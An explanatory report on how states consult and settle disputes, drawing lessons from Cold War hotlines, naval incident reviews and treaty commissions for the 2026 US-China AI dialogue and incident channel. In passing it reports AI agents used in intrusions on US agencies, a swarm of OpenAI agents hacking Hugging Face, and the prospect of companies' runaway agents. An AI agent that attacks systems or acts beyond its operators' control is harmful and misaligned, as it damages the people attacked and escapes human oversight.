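# International consultation and dispute settlement on AI security risks

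## How states consult, how they settle disputes, and which AI risks are at issue

Governments discuss and argue over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) at leaders' summits, in expert groups and United Nations dialogues, before trade panels and courts, and in commissions set up by some treaties. An AI security risk is a danger to states or their people from AI, through attack, accident, loss of human control, military use, or the theft of models and chips. Governments deal with these risks through consultation and dispute settlement. Consultation means structured talks in which governments exchange information or views without being bound to a result. Dispute settlement means any agreed way of resolving a disagreement between states, from negotiation to a court judgment.

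The Charter of the United Nations obliges members to settle their disputes peacefully. Article 33 lists the means: negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, resort to regional organisations, and any other peaceful means the parties choose. The article covers disputes that are likely to endanger international peace if they continue, so a dispute over a copied chatbot might well fall outside it, although states use the same means for smaller disputes too.

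### From negotiation to judgment

Merrills points out in *International Dispute Settlement* that the Charter sets no order of priority among these means. But the list runs roughly from the means that leave the parties in full control to those that leave them the least control.

In a negotiation, only the disputing states take part, and both must accept any outcome. Canada and Denmark negotiated an end to their long dispute over Hans Island, a bare rock between Canada and Greenland, in 2022 by agreeing to draw a border across it. Most disputes between states that do end are settled by negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992).

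In an enquiry, states ask outsiders only to establish the facts of a dispute. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of admirals found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. The Hague Convention of 1907 recommended enquiry only for disputes "involving neither honour nor essential interests", which excludes many of the incidents where agreed facts would be most useful.

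A mediator joins the talks and suggests terms, which either side may refuse. Pope John Paul II mediated when Argentina and Chile came close to war over islands in the Beagle Channel in 1978, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1984. In conciliation, which is more formal, a commission studies the whole dispute and proposes a settlement, which the parties may also refuse. Timor-Leste took Australia to conciliation over their sea border in 2016 because Australia had withdrawn such disputes from courts and arbitrators. They signed a border treaty in 2018.

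In arbitration, the parties choose the arbitrators and frame the question, but they must accept the outcome. In the Lake Lanoux case of 1957, Spain argued that France needed Spanish consent for a hydroelectric scheme in the Pyrenees. The arbitrators rejected that argument but held that France did have to consult Spain. In judicial settlement, the parties have less control, because a standing court has its own judges and procedure. Argentina sued Uruguay in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, over two pulp mills on their border river. In 2010 the Court ruled that Uruguay had failed in its duties to notify and consult Argentina, but dismissed the claim of ecological harm. Arbitration and judicial settlement are the two forms of adjudication, which produces a binding decision under law.

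Treaties often combine several of these means in a sequence. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, the parties to a dispute first exchange views, and the dispute can go to a court or an arbitration panel if other means fail. The ICJ has held more than once that a case can go ahead while the parties are still negotiating. If the parties cannot settle a dispute that threatens peace, the Charter requires them to refer it to the Security Council, which under this part of the Charter can recommend terms but cannot impose them.

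### Consultation needs no accusation

Article 33 does not mention consultation. The United Nations handbook treats it as a variety of negotiation, and Merrills treats it as negotiation that takes place early enough to prevent a dispute. Merrills defines a dispute as a specific disagreement over fact, law or policy in which one party's claim meets refusal, counter-claim or denial. Dispute settlement therefore needs a claim and a respondent, but a government that thinks its plans may harm a neighbour can consult that neighbour before anyone has made a claim or done anything wrong. Merrills adds that a government can easily make a small change to a plan while it is still deciding, but the same change can look like surrender to foreign pressure once the plan is public.

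Consultation differs from a duty of notification, which only requires a state to announce what it is about to do, and from a duty to obtain prior consent, which gives the other state a veto. Britain and Argentina combined all three in 1990, eight years after the Falklands war. They opened a direct communication link, promised at least twenty-five days' written notice of larger air and naval movements in the south-western Atlantic, and made sensitive movements close to either coast subject to mutual agreement. Diplomats call modest steps like the link and the notice period confidence-building measures, because they lower the chance that one side misreads the other. An incident channel, a designated line through which one government warns or questions another about an AI incident, would be a measure of the same type. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim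 and Kok, 2026) reported that the United States proposed one to China in September 2026.

A treaty can also make consultation compulsory, and a state that fails to consult can then be sued, as Uruguay was. In 2003, Malaysia brought a case against Singapore, complaining that it had begun reclaiming land in the Straits of Johor without notice or consultation. The Law of the Sea tribunal required the two states to set up a group of independent experts, whose recommendations became the basis of a settlement that created a joint mechanism for future cooperation. Merrills is nonetheless cautious about compulsory consultation, because it slows decisions and narrows a government's options, and states prefer to consult voluntarily. It has proved hard to turn into a lasting institution except where each side expects the other to reciprocate.

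### Consent, consensus and binding force

No international court can judge a state without that state's agreement, a rule that lawyers call consent to jurisdiction. A state can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) by special agreement, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by unilateral declaration, according to a handbook from the Swiss foreign ministry. All 193 UN members are parties to the Court's Statute, but the United Nations counted only 74 states in 2025 with declarations recognising the Court's jurisdiction as compulsory. China is not on that list, and the United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s. More than 300 treaties give the Court jurisdiction over particular kinds of dispute, so for a state without a declaration, the Court's jurisdiction largely depends on whether one of those treaties covers the dispute.

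In September 2025, Mali asked the ICJ to hear a complaint that Algerian forces had destroyed a Malian reconnaissance drone over Malian territory, which Mali called an act of aggression. Because Algeria had not already consented to the Court's jurisdiction, the Court sent it the application but did not enter the case on its list, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). The case cannot proceed unless Algeria consents, however strong Mali's evidence is.

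Consent matters outside the courtroom too. Negotiations begin only if the invited state accepts the invitation, unless a treaty already obliges it to talk.

When many states meet, they also need a rule for making decisions. Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so a state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work this way. The UN General Assembly can decide by majority vote, so outvoted states cannot block a resolution, but they may be the states whose conduct matters most. Consensus keeps powerful states in the talks but usually leads to a weaker text or none.

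Arbitral awards and ICJ judgments bind the parties, while mediators' proposals, conciliators' reports and most General Assembly resolutions do not. A non-binding process can still succeed where a binding one has failed. Argentina rejected the binding arbitral award in its dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel, but the Pope's later mediation succeeded. A state can also have a binding duty to take part while remaining free to reject the result. The Lake Lanoux arbitrators said that a state with a duty to consult, though not to agree, could face sanctions for breaking off talks without good reason or for abnormal delays.

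### Official, semi-official and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. In official dialogue, or track one, the participants speak for their governments and can commit them. In semi-official dialogue, or track 1.5, officials meet with outside experts, sometimes in a private capacity. The Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence conference that a London think tank organises in Singapore, is a well-known example. In unofficial dialogue, or track two, the participants are experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments.

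The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Western and Chinese scientists, are of this last kind. Participants at their Venice meeting singled out research on verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre, as work that rivals could share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They judged verification and common protocols easier to cooperate on than joint testing of models, because tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons involve information that governments guard closely.

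Such meetings cannot guarantee that any government will act, but they can help prepare for it. According to the United Nations handbook, states have sometimes let former ministers or university rectors conduct the actual negotiations.

### Five classes of AI security risk

The type of risk also affects what a forum can do. Two rivals may both want to prevent some AI security risks, while with other risks one rival may benefit from harm to the other.

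AI-assisted attacks come first because they are already frequent. On 1 December 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that it had responded to numerous intrusions at government bodies and infrastructure operators by attackers using AI agents (Greig 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). These agents are systems that take actions on computers with little human direction. Rival states share this danger when the attackers are criminals, who can turn the same tools on either country, but not when one of the states is the attacker. According to US officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, hackers tied to China are suspected of using one such tool, Artex, to enter CIA and FBI networks. China has denied such accusations in the past. If this accusation is true, China gained from the breaches at the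 United States' expense.

Accidents and loss of control are the risks that states most clearly share. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and a swarm like that could as easily have hit a company in Shanghai. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident channel would not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities". But sharing a danger does not guarantee that states will put it on the agenda. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that US-China measures will begin with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and will reach loss of control only in the most optimistic scenario. One reason for hesitation, according to Bucknall and colleagues, is that research that makes a system safer can also make it more capable, and a government may not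 want its rival to have the improvement.

Rival states compete over military AI but also share an interest in limiting some of its risks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in early 2026 with help from Maven, an AI-enabled command and intelligence system. Such speed is a military advantage that armies are reluctant to give up. But a war that started because a machine misread a radar screen would be a disaster for both sides, and rivals have found some common ground on this risk. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

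When one side steals or copies the other's models, its gain is mostly the other's loss. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation, which involves training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and China called the charge groundless. Rivals still share a small interest in preventing theft, because a criminal group with a stolen model could threaten everyone. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals might develop common standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if each kept its actual defences secret.

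Chip control is the class with the least common ground. The United States uses export controls on chips, rules that forbid or license their sale abroad, to keep its lead over China. According to Fudan University, US terms for chip sales around the time of the Trump-Xi meeting of May 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which heightened Chinese worries about tampering and hidden backdoors.

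Governments and analysts disagree about whether talks can cover shared AI risks while leaving contested issues aside. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that US-China talks should stick to common technical risks and exclude export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise rejects any bargain that trades chips for safety commitments. This separation looks less natural from Beijing, where the security institute Tsinghua CISS observes that the US wants to talk about shared risks while increasingly treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

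One precedent for helping a rival without a trade dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. It did so because an accident on the Soviet side would have endangered Americans too. The early designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, but much of AI safety may be too complex to explain without revealing sensitive information. According to China-US Focus, shared US-Chinese concerns about AI have so far rarely led to practical cooperation.

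### Four questions for any forum

A summit, a court and a treaty commission have little in common on paper. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Who can start the process? Any UN member can bring a dispute to the Security Council, but only a state can sue in the ICJ, so a company whose model a foreign rival has copied must persuade its government to act.
2. What must the other side do? It may be free to ignore the request, or it may have to attend, hand over information or defend itself before judges.
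3. What can the process decide? Some bodies can only record views. Others establish facts, recommend terms or order a state to change its conduct.
4. What has it left out? A mandate may exclude a subject from the start, one state's objection may remove it, or no government may ever have raised it.

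## What earlier hotlines and treaty commissions achieved

The United States has run hotlines, naval reviews and treaty commissions with its main rivals since 1963. They are the closest thing to evidence of what a channel on AI risks between hostile governments could do, because historians can now read many of the messages and complaints that passed through them. Their results have been mixed, and faulty equipment explains very little of what went wrong.

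### The hotline in the Six-Day War

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. Negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how badly the two leaders needed one, and in June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum that set up a teletype line. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon 2017), the planners dropped the original idea of a telephone because a leader on the phone might lose his temper or decide too fast, and an interpreter might mistranslate a phrase.

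Either leader could start an exchange at any hour. The memorandum obliged each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but nothing obliged him to reply. The United States wanted to reserve the line for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to *Hotline*, an account by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The leaders first used it in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The crisis had been building since mid-May, and late that month the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged letters about it through their embassies. Kosygin sent his first hotline message on 5 June, about six hours after the fighting began, and by 10 June the two had exchanged 19 messages.

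The most useful of them concerned the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. American carrier planes took off towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could easily have thought they were joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline what had happened and why the planes were flying. With that information, Moscow no longer had reason to be alarmed by the flight. Kosygin passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

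An exchange two days earlier was only partly successful. Soviet newspapers had accused the United States of fighting on Israel's side, and Johnson complained that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow then asked the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes in the fighting, and Soviet newspapers stopped making the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the enquiry, so American diplomats spent days rebutting an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

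On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance. Johnson made no threat in return and reported that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. After six messages in little more than three hours, the danger had passed. Simon and Simon mainly credit calm judgment in Washington. They also found that the leaders' messages moved faster than the rest of their diplomacy. That same day a KGB officer had lunch with a State Department official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but it was too late to affect anything. Johnson later praised the line for easing the situation, but Simon and Simon think the record only partly supports this.

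### The navies' yearly review

Through the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, sometimes fatally. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had been making close passes at the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. In 1972 the US Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and banned mock attacks, aerobatics over ships and shining lights onto another ship's bridge.

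Either navy can raise an incident, using the naval attachés in the two capitals rather than foreign ministries. The navies then discuss the year's incidents at an annual review, which FAS also lists among the terms, and no outsider decides who was right. The first review produced a protocol, signed in 1973, that extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships.

The number of incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, though nobody has published a very good count. Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy lawyer, writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that it dropped from 100 to 40 a year within two years. He takes the figure from another author and does not explain how the incidents were counted. The agreement also came at the high point of détente, when both governments wanted calmer relations anyway. Incidents continued after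 it was signed, and the naval historian David Winkler lists more than 300 since 1972 involving the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies, according to Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*. The more persuasive evidence is from 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. Pedrozo gives the agreement some of the credit, even though he argues against signing a similar one with China.

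The reviews also continued when relations were very poor. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a case from April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the US Navy sent the USS Harlan County to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. American officials counted six Soviet violations in eight days and protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington. Pentagon officials had already discussed postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May, because of Afghanistan. After two more violations, the head of the US Navy also considered postponing it. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach of the whole agreement.

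Cifrino won the argument and the delegation flew to Moscow. The Americans turned down the lavish outings, which annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Three years later the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when his side raised a pattern of harassment at the reviews, "those practices stopped". Lehman was a hard-liner on the Soviet Union and had little reason to flatter it. The Americans had in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

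The agreement covers only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered disputed waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. A book review from Air University notes that the rules were no longer clear in such waters.

### Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also of 1972, barred both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles. It set up the Standing Consultative Commission, the best-known of the consultative commissions, which are standing bodies where treaty parties raise doubts about compliance in private. Either side could raise a suspicion, but the other chose what information to give, and the commission could settle a question only if both agreed. In the 1970s this process often resolved complaints. The Soviets stopped using an air-defence radar during missile tests after the Americans complained, and the Americans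 altered the shelters over some of their missile silos after a Soviet complaint.

A much harder case arose in July 1983, when the United States detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inland could help direct a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and its antenna pointed northeast across Soviet territory.

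The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty and asked him to halt construction while they discussed it. Starodubov called the charge groundless and said the radar would track spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. Ellis answered that the radar could not follow the launch or landing of Soviet crewed spacecraft from its location, and that it closely resembled radars the Soviets themselves had identified as early-warning radars. The commission's talks were secret, but this exchange became public when administration sources gave a classified report to a Washington Times reporter, Gertz (1985), who described it in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*.

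For years neither side changed its position. On 18 December 1986 a British minister told the House of Lords that the United States had still received no satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986). Six days later Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote in an internal note, later published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. He added that Soviet representatives had given the Americans numerous explanations about space tracking. At least some officials in Moscow therefore knew that the Americans were right, and they would have learned nothing from further technical meetings.

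In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, which would have held back President Reagan's planned missile shield, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. At a treaty review in Geneva the next month, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov conceded over lunch with his American counterpart, William Burns, that the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested limiting its beam, and later suggested running it jointly. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, and asked the Americans not to gloat if Moscow gave way. Burns would accept only demolition, and the review ended without agreement, according to the messages collected in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

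In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar station was "an open violation" and as big as the Egyptian pyramids. It never went into service. Podvig (2002) writes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the Soviets had suspended work on it after the American challenge.

Resolving the radar dispute took six years and a new Soviet leadership. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, thought the commission was unsuited to the task. He told the Los Angeles Times that "the SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," whereas the problem was violations (*Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis by Everard, instead blames the Reagan administration for playing down the commission and airing its accusations in the press. Both views have some merit. The commission could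 not make Moscow tear down an expensive radar, but it did get Starodubov to commit himself to a specific explanation that American analysts could check. It also inherited a drafting failure. American negotiators reported in 1988 that the two sides had left criteria unsettled in 1972, and that this had given the Soviets their cover story (US State Department, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*).

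### Russia's biological weapons complaint

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The parties promise in Article V to consult one another about any problem in applying the convention, and a party that finds another in breach can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. In 1986 and 1991 the parties worked out a procedure for formal consultative meetings, which any party can request. Cuba used the procedure in 1997 to accuse the United States of spreading crop pests, but the meeting did not settle the dispute.

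Russia requested the second such meeting on 29 June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It claimed that the United States and Ukraine were running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. According to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia had first sent the United States a set of questions on 13 June, which the Americans said contained no actual questions. They replied on 23 June, but Russia called the reply insubstantial.

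Delegations from 89 parties met in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. They met in private and kept no summary records, but any state could publish its own papers, and more than 70 are now available. Russia based its case on an American patent that it thought usable for biological warfare, germ collections that it said did not match the diseases common in Ukraine, a drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and Pentagon funding for the laboratories. The Americans and Ukrainians answered with technical presentations.

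The Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records no consensus on the outcome. Lentzos reviewed each state's statements and found that 42 states rejected the allegations. Eight thought that Russia was entitled to ask or that questions remained, but none of them joined Russia in alleging a breach. The other 25 took no public position.

Russia then became the first state to invoke Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen members, including Russia, to report within about a month. On 2 November China and Russia voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Their reasons are in the UN Security Council's record, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022). Mexico was willing in principle to use Article VI, but found no credible evidence and objected that no state can be both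 judge and jury. Norway abstained because it wanted to protect the article for future complaints made in good faith.

A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. The United States could therefore have blocked an investigation even if the evidence had been excellent, and Russia could do the same if another state accused it.

The Geneva meeting went fairly well as consultation. Russia got detailed answers within ten weeks, and other governments could see how little support Russia had. But nobody there had the authority to establish the facts, and a UN official told the Security Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Even a true accusation might well have ended in the same "no consensus". The quarrel also spread to the convention's review conference that winter, where Russia blocked any mention of the meeting in the final document and the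 parties failed to agree on a formal review of the treaty. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) concluded that the year had exposed serious inadequacies in the Article V procedure.

### Calls that nobody took

China and the United States set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for nearly a week. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan. American officials spent hours trying to reach senior people in Beijing. China held the crew for eleven days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. In February 2023, after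 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence ministry turned down a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

The equipment was not at fault in any of the three cases. In 2023 Beijing openly treated the call as something Washington had to earn. Bureaucratic incentives may also have played a part. Simon and Simon remark that fast lines are poorly suited to political systems that do not reward officials for initiative. They were writing about the Soviet Union, but an officer in Beijing who answers the phone before the leadership has settled its position probably takes a similar risk.

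The two governments also disagree about what is allowed off China's coast. American officials say that surveillance there is lawful outside territorial waters, while Beijing calls it a threat to national security. The American and Soviet navies both wanted free access to the oceans, so they could agree on how to behave at sea without arguing about who had a right to be there. Pedrozo doubts that China and the United States could do the same.

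The two militaries did discuss the collision through a slower channel, a 1998 agreement to consult on safety at sea. They met in Guam in September 2001 and again in Beijing that December.

### The New START commission

New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year. The two sides used it to argue in private over issues such as whether the United States had really made some of its bombers and submarine launch tubes unable to carry or fire nuclear weapons. The commission last met in October 2021. The two sides planned a session in Cairo for late November 2022, mainly to discuss restarting inspections they had stopped during the pandemic, but Russia called it off just before it was due to start.

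In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in breach of New START for refusing inspections and failing to convene the treaty's consultative commission. Washington could do little more under the treaty, which provided no court or arbitrator. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without the commission meeting again.

In both 1980 and 2022, Moscow had just invaded a neighbour and was barely on speaking terms with Washington, yet the two sides met in 1980 and not in 2022. One difference is that in 1980 the side with complaints wanted a meeting to raise them, while in 2022 Russia had more to gain by staying away. Russia did say it would continue to notify the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. These notifications are routine and require no meeting, and both sides badly need them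 to avoid mistaking a test for an attack.

### What the durable channels had in common

The people who ran the channels that lasted had practical knowledge of the operations they discussed. Two admirals discussing a near-collision, for example, both understand how long a destroyer takes to turn. Soviet officers at the 1980 review in Moscow clearly cared more about their own service than about defending the war in Afghanistan. The subject was narrow enough that neither navy had to concede anything about the wider rivalry.

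Routine mattered at least as much. Holding an annual meeting sends no signal, so a government has to justify cancelling it. Leaders hardly ever use a crisis hotline, by contrast, so each call is seen as significant in itself.

The value of privacy is harder to judge. Karpov would hardly have admitted in public that the radar was in the wrong place, and Lehman's fighter pilots could change their habits without anyone calling it a retreat. But privacy also let Soviet officials repeat the space-tracking story for years without embarrassment, and outsiders learned almost nothing from Cuba's 1997 case. Privacy seems to help when both sides want to fix a problem, but if one side is stalling, it mostly helps that side.

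Governments tend to set up narrow technical channels on subjects where they already partly agree. Some of the naval agreement's success must come from that choice of subject, and copying its format would not reproduce that part.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The navies could make their agreement work because they commanded the ships. Pedrozo's best argument against a similar agreement with China was that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover the civilian agencies, fishing boats and cargo ships that did most of the harassing. The problem is worse for AI because private companies build and run most of the strongest systems, including the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. An official using an incident channel may therefore be answering for engineers who do not report to the government.

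The Krasnoyarsk radar was 22 storeys tall. Satellites could photograph it, analysts could work out from its position which areas it could monitor, and after the Soviets agreed to demolish it, anyone could check that it was gone. A trained model is a set of files, so if a government promises to delete a dangerous one, no satellite can show whether somebody kept a copy. Thieves can also copy the files without the owner losing them. Starodubov's excuse failed because the radar's location contradicted it, but a false statement about a model would rarely be so easy to catch.

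At sea, each side also knew whose ship had come too close. The victim of an AI attack may not know for weeks whether it came from a government, a criminal group or a company's runaway agent. Washington or Beijing would then have to use an incident channel to ask who was responsible before it could complain, and the other government might not know either. Johnson could explain to Kosygin what his planes were doing because the navy reported to him. When a company loses control of an agent, the president of its country can send that kind of message only if the company has already told the government.

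## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel between their governments. Each government announced this in three sentences, and by mid-November neither had explained who would answer the channel or which incidents it would cover. Any assessment of its prospects rests mostly on the two years of meetings that preceded it and on what such a channel needs to work.

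### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", a diplomatic phrase that usually indicates polite disagreement.

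The two delegations had different purposes. China's foreign ministry put its North America department in charge and gave the science, industry and internet agencies supporting roles. Beijing seems to have treated AI much as it once treated climate change, as a topic that might steady the whole relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global rules, while the Americans were wary of even using the word "rules".

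Both sides said they wanted to continue, and they later agreed to a second round, but it never took place, probably because neither delegation could give the other what it wanted and no deadline forced them to try again. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and more interested in bargaining over chips and computing power. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks while AI incidents multiplied.

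When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met for the last time as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' leaders had never formally said this before. The promise was easy to make, since neither president wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also covers only the final decision. If an AI system misread radar data and generated a false warning of incoming missiles, a president would still decide whether to launch, but on the basis of false information.

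### From Beijing to New York

New American models brought AI back onto the agenda in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that criminals or states could use AI to attack American banks at scale. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment article published the day before the two presidents met in Beijing, argued that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and that a model from either country could do catastrophic harm anywhere.

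The Chinese foreign ministry said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI at their Beijing summit that month. The White House had not formally announced this by then. Trump told Fox News that the two had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while competing. Bessent sounded keener, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

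Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments intended to meet in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that this would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. On 4 September, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that Bessent would lead talks in the middle of the month, but a Treasury spokesperson said that no meeting was planned.

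Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security when he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters on 20 September. Four days earlier, he had told the news site Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the morning after the meeting, reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the idea.

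### Two announcements of one agreement

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late on the night of Friday the 25th, the White House released a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel. Neither side has published anything on AI signed by the presidents, so the two accounts can both be right.

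The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text, which the State Council released that Saturday, is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word.

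| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Whether it exists yet | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
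| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

According to the fact sheet, both leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese text contains no such agreement, and Chinese officials still say "AI". For now the two names cover the same incidents, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general. There is a small risk that a later American official will read the phrase literally and exclude incidents caused by less capable AI, such as an ordinary AI agent breaking into a bank.

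A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, so both governments apparently counted the New York talks as the first. Both also describe the channel as not yet set up. Neither text defines an incident, obliges anyone to report one, or requires an answer.

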